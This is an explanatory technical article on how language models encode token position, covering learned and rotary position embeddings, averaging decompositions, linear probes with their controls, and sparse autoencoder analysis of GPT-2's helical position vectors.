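# Positional features in the residual stream: finding them with probes and sparse autoencoders

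## The residual stream and the two main ways a model receives position

Positional features are patterns in a language model's internal activations that track where a token is in a text and hardly depend on which token it is. Language models need this information because word order carries meaning. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but mean different things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, study these features partly to test their methods, since they can check the results by counting tokens. A more practical reason is that positional information also distorts tools they build for other purposes.

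### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token in a learned table and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

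Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so after any layer a token's vector equals its initial vector plus everything the blocks have added since. This running sum is the residual stream, and each token has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers interact. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different blocks can write into different directions without interfering. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, so positional information that enters early can still be there many layers later.

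Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each attention block runs several heads in parallel, and each head goes through the same steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. Write $x_m$ for the residual stream vector of the token at index $m$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_m = W_Q x_m$, a key $k_m = W_K x_m$ and a value $v_m = W_V x_m$, all of a smaller dimension $d_h$ (often 64 or 128). It then scores token $n$ for token $m$ by the dot product of the query of $m$ with the key of $n$:

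$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top k_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which another learned matrix $W_O$ maps back to the width of the stream:

$$a_{m,n} = \frac{e^{s_{m,n}}}{\sum_{j \le m} e^{s_{m,j}}}, \qquad \text{output}_m = W_O \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n} v_n$$

Both sums stop at $m$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. During training the model predicts the next token at every index at once, so without the mask it could copy each next token from the input.

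These formulas depend on position only through the cut-off at $m$. If the input vectors $x_n$ depend only on the tokens, then shuffling all the tokens before the last one leaves the first attention block's output at the last token unchanged, because the block adds up the same terms in a different order. Designers therefore supply position separately, in one of two main ways.

### A vector added at the input

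GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a second learned table beside the one for tokens. This table holds one vector $p_i$ for each index $i$ up to a maximum length $L$, and the model adds it to the token's vector $e_i$ before the first layer:

$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

These are learned position embeddings. Training sets the entries of $p_i$ as it does every other weight, so nothing fixes in advance what the vectors look like or how $p_{10}$ relates to $p_{11}$. The table ends at $L$, so a token beyond that index has no vector.

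Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, discuss what the addition does to attention. Put the sum into the dot product, and the score splits into four parts:

$$q_m^\top k_n = e_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K e_n + e_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K p_n + p_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K e_n + p_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K p_n$$

The first part compares token with token, and the last compares index with index. The middle two let a head favour, for example, a certain kind of token when the current index is low. Every head in the first layer can therefore use absolute position (the index counted from the start of the input). Later heads can too, as long as the position vector remains in the stream.

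### A rotation inside attention

Su and colleagues proposed a different scheme, rotary position embedding (RoPE). Each head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with the index, just before it takes their dot product. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream.

Take a head with only two dimensions first. The rotation for index $m$ is the matrix

$$R(m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

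which turns a vector through the angle $m\theta$ and leaves its length alone. A real head has $d_h$ dimensions, which RoPE groups into $d_h/2$ pairs. Each pair gets its own rotation with its own speed, $\theta_j = 10000^{-2(j-1)/d_h}$ for $j = 1, \dots, d_h/2$, and the full $R(m)$ has these small rotations along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first pair turns by one radian per token and comes full circle after a little more than six tokens. In a head with 64 dimensions, the slowest pair needs about 47,000. Fast pairs separate near neighbours, and slow pairs separate tokens that are far apart.

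The scheme depends on one identity. Transposing a rotation matrix flips the sign of the sines, which gives the rotation in the opposite direction, so $R(m)^\top = R(-m)$. Multiply this by $R(n)$:

$$R(m)^\top R(n) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta \cos n\theta + \sin m\theta \sin n\theta & \sin m\theta \cos n\theta - \cos m\theta \sin n\theta \\ \cos m\theta \sin n\theta - \sin m\theta \cos n\theta & \cos m\theta \cos n\theta + \sin m\theta \sin n\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

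By the addition formulas for sine and cosine, the diagonal entries equal $\cos((n-m)\theta)$ and the other two are $-\sin((n-m)\theta)$ and $\sin((n-m)\theta)$. That is the matrix $R(n-m)$. The same holds in every pair, so for the whole head

$$(R(m)\,q_m)^\top (R(n)\,k_n) = q_m^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\, k_n = q_m^\top R(n-m)\, k_n$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two indices. A query at index 7 and a key at index 5 get the same score as they would at indices 507 and 505.

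RoPE has become a standard choice. EleutherAI's 2021 blog post *Rotary Embeddings* reported a held-out loss of 2.173 with RoPE, against 2.240 with learned position vectors, in otherwise similar models of a little over a billion parameters. According to *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026), Meta's LLaMA models and most of Alibaba's Qwen models rotate every dimension of each head. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which are often used in interpretability research, rotate a quarter of them. Khan and colleagues trained models with different fractions and found that rotating 10% or more of the dimensions gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all of them. The identity above still holds under partial rotation, because the unrotated dimensions contribute an ordinary dot product that contains no position index.

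A rotary model adds no position information to the token vectors at the input. Its attention scores depend on position only through the difference between two tokens' indices, and EleutherAI describes the dot product under RoPE as "discarding absolute position". RoPE also leaves the values unrotated, as the formulas in *Translution* (2025) make explicit, so attention does not add the index to the content it moves. The feed-forward blocks apply the same weights at every index. Adding 500 to every index therefore leaves the output of every layer unchanged. One would therefore expect the residual stream of a rotary model to reflect which tokens are present and how far apart they are, but not how far any of them is from the start.

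Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction in discussing induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They note that if the stream holds position embeddings, a model has a second way to build such a head, using a kind of arithmetic on positions. With rotary attention, they say, the embeddings are not available in the stream. That is correct, but rotary models still hold absolute position in their residual streams, so the argument from the scores must be incomplete.

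### What "position" can mean

So far position has meant the index of a token from the start of the input. A token also has other positions, such as its place in the sequence of words or its distance from the last sentence break, and they are easy to confuse in an experiment. Many models put a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token at index 0 of every input. With such a model, if each word and full stop in "The ship sailed. Nobody waved." is one token, "waved" has index 6. It is also the fifth word and the second token after the sentence break. If the tokenizer splits "Nobody" into two pieces, "waved" moves to index 7 and becomes the third token after the break, but it is still the fifth word.

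One can also count from the last paragraph or line break, and in a short text many of these counts coincide. In the first sentence, the index from the start of the text equals the distance from the start of the sentence, so an activation that rises steadily over the first twenty tokens could track either. Only a text with several sentences can separate them. Code and verse are useful for isolating the count from the last line break, because they have frequent line breaks.

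The start of the input may not be the start of a document either. EleutherAI notes that developers commonly pack short texts together into one training sequence and cut others in the middle, which makes learned absolute positions less meaningful. For example, index 600 may hold the third word of a new article. GPT-2's position vectors encode the index from the start of the input. RoPE gives attention the distance between two tokens, which is a property of the pair rather than of either token. Neither scheme supplies the word index or the distance from the last break, so a model that has these in its activations must have computed them.

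### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict some property from an activation, while the language model itself stays fixed. To probe for position, one runs many texts through the model, saves the residual stream vectors $x_i$ at a chosen layer together with their indices $i$, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$w^\top x_i + b \approx i$$

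with the smallest possible squared error. One then measures the error on texts that the fit did not include. An alternative treats each index, or each range of indices, as a category and trains a classifier with one weight vector per category.

The probe is kept linear because every block begins by applying a linear map to the stream (setting aside a normalisation step), so later blocks could directly read any property that a linear probe can recover. A more powerful probe might compute the position from scattered clues, so its success would reveal less about the model. Even a linear probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

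### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires choosing a property beforehand, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary and reconstructs each activation from a few of its entries. The method rests on the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once. Position does not fit this condition neatly, because every token has a position.

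Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models. Their encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, so a coefficient is either positive or exactly zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions $f_i$, which are the rows of $M$:

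$$\hat{x} = M^\top c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with an activation strength $c_i$ that changes from token to token and a direction $f_i$ that stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both the encoder and decoder. Many other SAEs learn two separate matrices, and a latent's direction is then its column in the decoder. Researchers choose the number of latents. A dictionary twice as wide as Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream has 1,024 latents.

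Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity penalty is the sum of all the coefficients times a constant $\alpha$. It pushes the SAE to keep the sum of the coefficients small for each activation, and in practice to use few latents. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction $f_i$, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match.

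Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. If three latents fire on a token with strengths 3, 0.5 and 0.5, L0 is 3, while the sum in the penalty is 4. Training uses the sum because a slight change in a strength doesn't change the count, so the count provides no useful gradient. A larger $\alpha$ lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse, so an L0 figure is hard to interpret without the reconstruction error.

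Cunningham and colleagues examined a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they ablated it by subtracting it from the residual stream, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than the score for any other token. An SAE latent for a positional feature would depend on a token's position rather than its identity. For example, it might fire on any token between indices 10 and 20.

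### The order of work

An investigation of position best begins with averages and probes, which take little compute and show whether a given layer holds positional information at all. If it does, an SAE can show which latents carry it. In a rotary model, the investigator then has to find where the information comes from, since the input contains no position vector. To test whether the model uses the information, the investigator removes or alters it and measures how the model's predictions change. People who train SAEs to study something else want to keep position from taking up latents they need for other things.

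## Reading position from activations with averages and linear probes

### Averaging over many texts

The simplest way to look for positional information is to run many texts through a model and average the residual stream vectors at each index. Averaging over unrelated texts cancels most of what is particular to any one of them, so a systematic difference between the average at index 40 and the average at index 80 should come from position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turned this idea into a decomposition with four parts. Take $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, fix a layer, and write $h_{c,t}$ for the vector of the token at index $t$ of text $c$. Then

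$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \text{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \text{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all tokens. The positional component $\text{pos}_t$ is the average vector at index $t$ minus $\mu$. The context mean $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average vector over text $c$ minus $\mu$, so it captures things like topic. The remainder holds everything else, including most of what depends on the individual token. This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance, which splits a measurement into the effects of two factors, here index and text.

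A small example uses one coordinate of the stream, with three texts of four tokens:

| | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Text mean | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 12 | +2 |
| Text B | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Text C | 5 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 8 | −2 |
| Mean at index | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 10 | |
| pos | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | | |

The overall mean is 10. The token at index 1 of text A has the value 10, which splits into 10 (overall mean) − 1 (position) + 2 (text) − 1 (remainder). The squared distances of all twelve values from the overall mean add up to 98, of which position accounts for 60, text for 32 and the remainder for 6. So position explains 61% of the variation in this coordinate. In a real model, we do the same for every coordinate and add up the squares.

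The equation holds for any data, because the remainder is whatever the other parts leave over. Interpreting $\text{pos}_t$ as the effect of position requires further assumptions. The content must have the same distribution at every index. If all the texts begin with a title, $\text{pos}_0$ to $\text{pos}_5$ will contain whatever the model computes for titles. The texts must also have equal length, since otherwise the averages at high indices come only from long documents. Finally, position must shift the average. If it pushes activations one way in half the texts and the opposite way in the other half, the two cancel and the effect ends up in the remainder. A count from the last line break mostly disappears from $\text{pos}_t$ for a similar reason, because breaks fall at different indices in different texts.

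Because of sampling noise, position means would differ slightly even in a model with no positional information. In each coordinate, an average over $C$ texts is off by roughly the standard deviation between texts divided by $\sqrt{C}$, which is 1/80 of that deviation for 6,400 texts. One should compare the spread of the position means with this error.

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to several trained models, using 6,400 texts for each measurement. To measure the size of the positional component, they divided its largest singular value (its extent along its strongest direction) by that of all the activations after subtracting $\mu$. In GPT-2 the ratio was 0.84 on web text, averaged over layers. In Llama 2, a rotary model, it was 0.14 on web text, 0.07 on Wikipedia and 0.21 on code. A few extreme tokens can raise the ratio because it reflects only the strongest direction, but the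 gap between the two models is wide. GPT-2's position means lie close to a subspace of about 11 of its 768 dimensions, where they trace a smooth spiral. They are also nearly orthogonal to the context means, with an overlap of 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random directions. In Llama 2 the overlap was 0.19 on web text, so the averages separate position from topic less well in that model.

In rotary models, how clearly the averages show absolute position depends heavily on the layer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged the activations at each token index over 32,000 text samples in a rotary version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). After layer 1, only the first four or so tokens had means that clearly differed from the rest. By layer 7, the means of all indices had spread out evenly. Measuring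 only the first layer would therefore suggest that the model holds almost no absolute position.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoided the problem of titles and openings by averaging over random tokens. He fed rotary Pythia models 32 sequences, each a BOS token followed by 127 tokens drawn uniformly at random, and averaged the vectors at the middle layer's input. With only 32 sequences, each mean has noise of about 18% of the standard deviation between sequences. He checked that anywhere from 4 to 128 sequences led to the same choice of two positional directions, but this is weaker evidence that the mean at any single index is accurate.

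### Fitting a probe

A linear probe directly measures how well we can predict a token's index from a single activation, which also varies with content. Finding a clear positional component is not enough to establish this. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code, and most of the effort goes into deciding how to set it up.

The labels are the token indices, and the investigator has to decide whether a BOS token counts as index 0. It helps to cut all texts to the same length, so that every index occurs equally often, and to start each excerpt at a random place in its document, so that index 0 isn't always the start of the document. The investigator then saves the residual stream after every layer and fits a separate probe to each, because information about position can appear in one layer and fade in another.

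For a probe that predicts the index as a number, the usual choice is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. With the activations as rows of a matrix $X$ and the indices in a vector $y$, both centred on their means, the solution is

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This works well if the index grows along some direction. When the position means follow a curve, as in GPT-2, one straight direction captures only part of it, and a classifier over the indices may do better. The classifier needs far more weights, though. For 128 indices in GPT-2 Small it has 98,304 of them, while the regression has 768, so it needs more data to avoid fitting noise. Grouping indices into bins is a common compromise.

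The test set should consist of whole documents that the probe did not see in training, because neighbouring tokens share a topic. For example, a document might mention a shipwreck at indices 40 to 45. If indices 41 and 43 are in the training set and 42 is in the test set, the probe can learn to predict about 42 whenever the topic is a shipwreck, and score well on the test token without using positional information.

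A probe's error is hard to interpret without the error of a constant guess for comparison. If indices 0 to 127 are equally common, the best constant guess is the middle, 63.5. Its root mean squared error equals the standard deviation of the indices, $\sqrt{(128^2-1)/12} \approx 37$, and its mean absolute error is exactly 32. Both errors grow in proportion to the length of the text, so a mean absolute error of 32 tokens would be a strong result on texts of 1,024 tokens, where the constant guess is off by 256 on average.

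Researchers often report $R^2$, the share of the variance in the indices that the probe explains. It is 0 for always guessing the mean index and 1 for a perfect probe. Multiplying the standard deviation of the indices by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ gives the typical error in tokens. With 128 indices, an $R^2$ of 0.9 means a typical error of about 12 tokens. Accuracy over bins is harder to interpret, because it counts a miss by one bin the same as a miss by ten.

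### Models with and without position encodings

The best-known position probe comes from *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022). At the time, it was common to assume that a transformer needs an explicit position scheme. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. One had no position encoding, and others had learned position embeddings, fixed sinusoidal vectors, or ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with the distance between the two tokens.

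The model without positional encodings predicted text almost as well as the models with them. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 13.10, against 13.05 with learned embeddings, 12.93 with sinusoidal vectors and 12.51 with ALiBi. Haviv and colleagues then froze the models and trained one probe for each layer to pick a token's index out of 1,024 classes. They scored each probe by the mean absolute distance between its guess and the true index. A uniform random guess would be off by about 341 tokens on average.

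After the first layer, the probe on the model without positional encodings did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers the model held usable position information, and by the middle layers the probe predicted token positions about as well as it did in the model with learned embeddings. The model without encodings even appeared to hold more positional information than the ALiBi model, which receives distances explicitly. In the last layers, the probe errors rose again in all the models. The predictions for the model without encodings were precise near the start of the sequence and became less precise further on.

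Haviv and colleagues used two-layer ReLU networks as probes, so their results show that the activations contain position information but not that a later block could read it with one linear step. They suggested that this information comes from the causal mask, since each token can attend to a different number of predecessors. To check this, they trained models that predict hidden words from both sides and have no causal mask. Without position encodings, these models failed to learn, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 for those with position encodings.

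The follow-up paper *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) used an untrained causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors. Probes could still estimate position, and their error fell as the number of layers grew.

### Probes on rotary models

Both results concern models with no rotary encoding, but the causal mask is the same in a rotary model. Recent probes fit the idea that the mask matters. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained small six-layer encoders, which read text in both directions and have no causal mask. They fitted ridge probes for absolute position on 400 documents of 512 tokens and tested them on 100 others, and averaged over five random seeds. The $R^2$ at each layer was:

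| Position scheme | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned position embedding | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned bias by distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The standard deviation of 512 indices is about 148, so the probe's typical error is 122 tokens at the rotary encoder's best layer and 143 at its last. Even the learned embeddings' $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 15 tokens. The learned embeddings also lose most of their position information in the last layer, as in the models of Haviv and colleagues. Lequeu and colleagues traced this partly to the training objective. Their architecture keeps position in a separate part of the vector and predicts words only from the rest. In a variant trained to predict words from the whole vector, the $R^2$ of the probe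 on the position part fell clearly in the last layer, but it did not in the original.

The signal is clearer in the causal rotary language model studied in *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), whose attention first compresses keys and values into a vector of 128 numbers. Linear probes sorted each token of 128-token texts into one of 16 bins of eight positions. At layer 12, probes on the residual stream were right 37.2% of the time, where chance is 6.25%. Probes on the compressed vector were right 21.7% of the time, which the paper calls "barely above chance", although it is more than three times chance. The probes were trained on about 10,000 tokens, which is few for 16 classes and a 512-dimensional stream. Accuracy also does not show whether wrong guesses fell in the next bin or at the other end of the text, so it cannot settle how precisely the model holds position. *How Vision Transformers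 Represent Position* (2026) reports that probes also recover a patch's row and column from rotary image models.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses a better method to train probes that predict an item's place in a list of 20, from the activations of rotary models and of one model without position encodings. It rescales every coordinate to the same spread, fits a classifier on 1,000 prompts at layer 15 of 30, and tests it on 1,000 separate prompts, repeating this eight times with fresh prompts to get a standard deviation. A second probe predicts which object an item mentions. The prompts put the objects in random order, so this label is independent of position, and the probe checks that the activations also carry content. The item number is still closely tied to the token index, because each item is a short phrase of nearly constant length.

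Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for absolute position in attention itself, using Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and 64 Wikipedia excerpts of 256 tokens. For each head, they first predicted the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ with one free parameter for every distance $i-j$, which captures any effect of distance alone. Then they added $i$ and $j$ as predictors and recorded how much $R^2$ rose. The largest rise in any head was 0.05 in Llama, 0.11 in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In each model, the thirty heads with the largest rises all passed a test against 500 random permutations. Absolute position therefore affects attention in rotary models, but in most heads it explains at most a few percent more of the variation than distance alone.

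### When absolute index passes for word index

A probe for one kind of position can score well by using information about another. The best-documented example is a quick 2023 experiment in Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, which tested whether GPT-2 Small keeps track of which word a token belongs to.

He built prompts from a fixed 19-token prefix followed by seven random lowercase words, each one to three tokens long. He took the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and trained a logistic regression to predict the word's position among the seven. He trained the probe on 10,000 examples and tested it on prompts whose words came from a held-out part of the dictionary. He did not record the accuracy, but his plot shows that the probe works well for the first few words and much worse for the later ones.

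However, later words also have higher token indices, which a probe could use to predict word position. Word lengths of one, two and three tokens are equally likely, so the last token of word $n$ lies on average $2n$ tokens past the prefix, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n/3}$. That is 0.8 tokens for the first word and 2.2 for the seventh. Guessing the most likely word for each token index is right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% by chance, and always right for the first word. A probe that reads GPT-2's position vectors and has no information about words should therefore score well, particularly on early words.

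To check for this, Nanda looked at tokens with the same index but different word numbers. The probe's guesses still leaned strongly toward the correct word, which an index-only probe could not achieve. He noted a remaining confound in word length. A word whose last token begins with a space has only one token, and a probe can easily detect that space. At a fixed index, a short word makes a higher word count more likely. A clean experiment would balance index and word length, for example by comparing third and fourth words that end at index 25 and have the same number of tokens. He listed the balanced dataset as a next step.

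Baldwin and Newkirk, in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with ten random words and measured about 75% accuracy over ten classes, best at layers 3 and 4. The 75% is hard to judge because they did not compare it with a guesser that sees only the token index, which would score higher if more of the words in their prompts were one token long. The F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.99 for the first word and 0.48 for the ninth.

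They then tested natural sentences, grouping word numbers into equally common ranges. With ten ranges, the probe on GPT-2 Small was right 63% of the time on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English prose, and 45% on presidential speeches. A probe on a randomly initialised model stayed at about 10%, which is good evidence that a linear probe cannot get the answer out of noise. Because the sentences start at varying token indices, word number is also less closely tied to absolute position. The trained model's activations could still be combining token index with a few cues about punctuation.

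### Controls

Most failures of position probes come from content that varies with position. The most direct check is to use random tokens, where only the index changes systematically from one position to the next. Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama the average effect of absolute position on attention was 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens, so natural openings and endings contributed little. Song and Zhong found that the mean activations at each position also kept their smooth shape on random tokens in BLOOM, an ALiBi model. However, random text is unlike anything in training, so a probe that works on natural text but fails on random tokens may have relied on content, or the model may process the unusual input differently.

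The first few tokens need separate treatment. Under the causal mask, the token at index 0 can attend only to itself, so when every input starts with BOS, its vector is the same in every text, as Ruscio and colleagues confirmed. Vectors at the start can also be very long, and a vector 30 times the usual length counts 900 times as much in a sum of squares. In the averaging method, this pulls the overall mean and every context mean toward index 0. A probe can also score above zero by recognising only these early tokens. If it identifies the first four of 128 tokens and treats the others alike, it already reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.09. This matters for early layers of rotary models, where Dong and colleagues found only about four distinct position means. The absolute-position effect that Ruscio and colleagues reported was also about four times as strong for tokens 0 to 4 as for tokens 5 to 11.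 The remedy is to drop index 0, or the first several tokens, and to report the error at each index instead of one average.

Shuffled labels test whether a probe has enough free weights to fit noise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the method, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. One trains a second probe on random labels, called the control task, and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's to get the real probe's selectivity. For absolute position, permuting the indices over all the tokens should raise the test error to that of a constant guess, which is 32 on texts of 128 tokens. If the error is well below that, something has leaked from the training set to the test set.

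For word index, or any other property that varies with position, the shuffle should preserve only the labels' link to absolute index. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that separate successful from failed hidden states taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where success is more common at some positions than at others. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual states. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same shuffle on Nanda's prompts, a control probe would reach no more than about 55% accuracy, and only accuracy above that would be evidence of a word count.

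Another way to keep the link is to swap whole label sequences between texts, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) does. In a bracket-matching task, predicting from the index alone gave 24.2% accuracy. The control probes stayed at that level, while the real ones reached 100%. This shuffle cannot test a probe for absolute index, because every text has the same labels (0, 1, 2 and so on) and swapping them changes nothing.

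### Why a high score does not show use

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that position information is available in the activations. A probe can read position from the untrained transformer's activations, although that network has learned no task that would use it. In a trained model, position information could likewise be a side effect of the causal mask, and later layers might ignore it. The model might also use position but read it along a different direction than the probe does. Activations have many correlated coordinates, so quite different weight vectors can predict the index about equally well.

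*Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the wider literature on probes. A sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input, so its accuracy is informative only when compared with a declared control. A poor score is also weak evidence that the model does not represent the property, because it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer. The model may represent it in another form or at another layer.

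Haviv and colleagues tested whether a model without positional encodings uses the positional information it acquires. When they shuffled all the tokens before a chosen one, the model's loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, and they concluded that the model uses this information. The experiment shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it uses an index counted from the start. Shuffling also destroys every phrase in the prefix, so loss would rise even in a model that relied only on which word came just before which other word. Nanda said explicitly that he had not shown that the model uses the directions his probe found for word index. Testing this requires changing the activations along those directions while the model runs and checking whether its predictions change.

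## Finding positional features in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a linear probe, an SAE is trained without labels, so it can show whether position stands out in a model's activations on its own. GPT-2 Small is convenient for testing this because the positional part of each activation at the input of its first layer is known. It is one row of a table with 1,024 rows of 768 numbers, and an SAE's latents can be compared with that table.

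### The shape of the position vectors

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For GPT-2 Small's position vectors, the first three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Plotted in these three dimensions, the vectors form a helix, a curve that winds around an axis as the index grows. Index 0 and index 1,023 lie off the curve. The first hundred or so vectors also deviate from it, and without them the remaining 924 form a cleaner helix that accounts for even more of the variance. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted six main components in pairs and found that the curve winds in all six, so three dimensions show only part of it. This fits the roughly 11 dimensions that Song and Zhong measured for the position means in GPT-2's residual stream.

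GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large have a similar helix, but GPT-2 XL's is much less regular. Stanford researchers trained five models of the same design on a public dataset, and their helices have more turns and look shakier.

Why training should produce a helix is unclear, but there is a plausible reason. Suppose the vectors lay exactly on a circle, with $p_n = (\cos n\varphi, \sin n\varphi)$. Rotating $p_n$ by the angle $k\varphi$ gives $p_{n+k}$, whatever $n$ is. An attention head could therefore learn a single rotation $R(k\varphi)$ and score token $n$ for token $m$ by

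$$p_m^\top R(k\varphi)\, p_n = \cos\big((m-n-k)\varphi\big)$$

which is largest when $n$ lies $k$ tokens before $m$. The head could look back a fixed distance from anywhere in the text, which RoPE achieves by design. On a pure circle the score would peak again one full turn earlier, and a drift along the axis helps to tell the turns apart. A straight line would allow the same look-back with a shift instead of a rotation, but 1,024 well-separated points on a line need some very long vectors. This explanation remains a conjecture.

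Long vectors would cause trouble because of LayerNorm, the normalisation step that GPT-2 applies before each block. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their spread, so that all vectors end up with about the same length. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, worked out what this does to the sum of a token vector $e_t$ and a position vector $p_i$. Leaving constants aside, the first attention block receives

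$$\frac{e_t + p_i}{\|e_t + p_i\|}$$

The denominator depends on both the token and the index, so the same word could enter the block with different strengths at different positions. If $e_t$ and $p_i$ are orthogonal, the denominator is $\sqrt{\|e_t\|^2 + \|p_i\|^2}$. If all position vectors also have the same length $C$, it is $\sqrt{\|e_t\|^2 + C^2}$, which doesn't depend on the index.

GPT-2 nearly meets both conditions. Gibson found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 indices in the small, medium and large models. The highest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector was 0.15, for a "glitch token" that hardly ever appeared in the training texts. Even in this worst case, treating the vectors as orthogonal gives a length for the sum that is off by at most 7%, because the neglected term $2 \times 0.15\,\|e_t\|\|p_i\|$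 can't exceed 15% of $\|e_t\|^2 + \|p_i\|^2$.

Position and token vectors also occupy mostly separate subspaces. About 30 directions capture nearly all of the position table, and most of them coincide with directions that the token vectors hardly use. They overlap slightly with the strongest token directions, for no obvious reason. The main position directions are also concentrated on about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so adding the two vectors is close to concatenating them. This makes position easy for an SAE to isolate, because a latent can respond to the position vector and not the token vector.

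### Other models with learned position embeddings

Not every model with a learned position table ends up with a helix. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of position vectors in several model families. In GPT-2, the similarity rises and falls periodically with distance, as expected for a helix. In Meta's OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model has the same pattern, but the 125-million-parameter model and the larger ones don't. Among the Galactica models, which were trained on academic papers, the smaller ones show some periodicity, while in the largest the similarity mostly declines with distance. Two models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained on Python code have different patterns.

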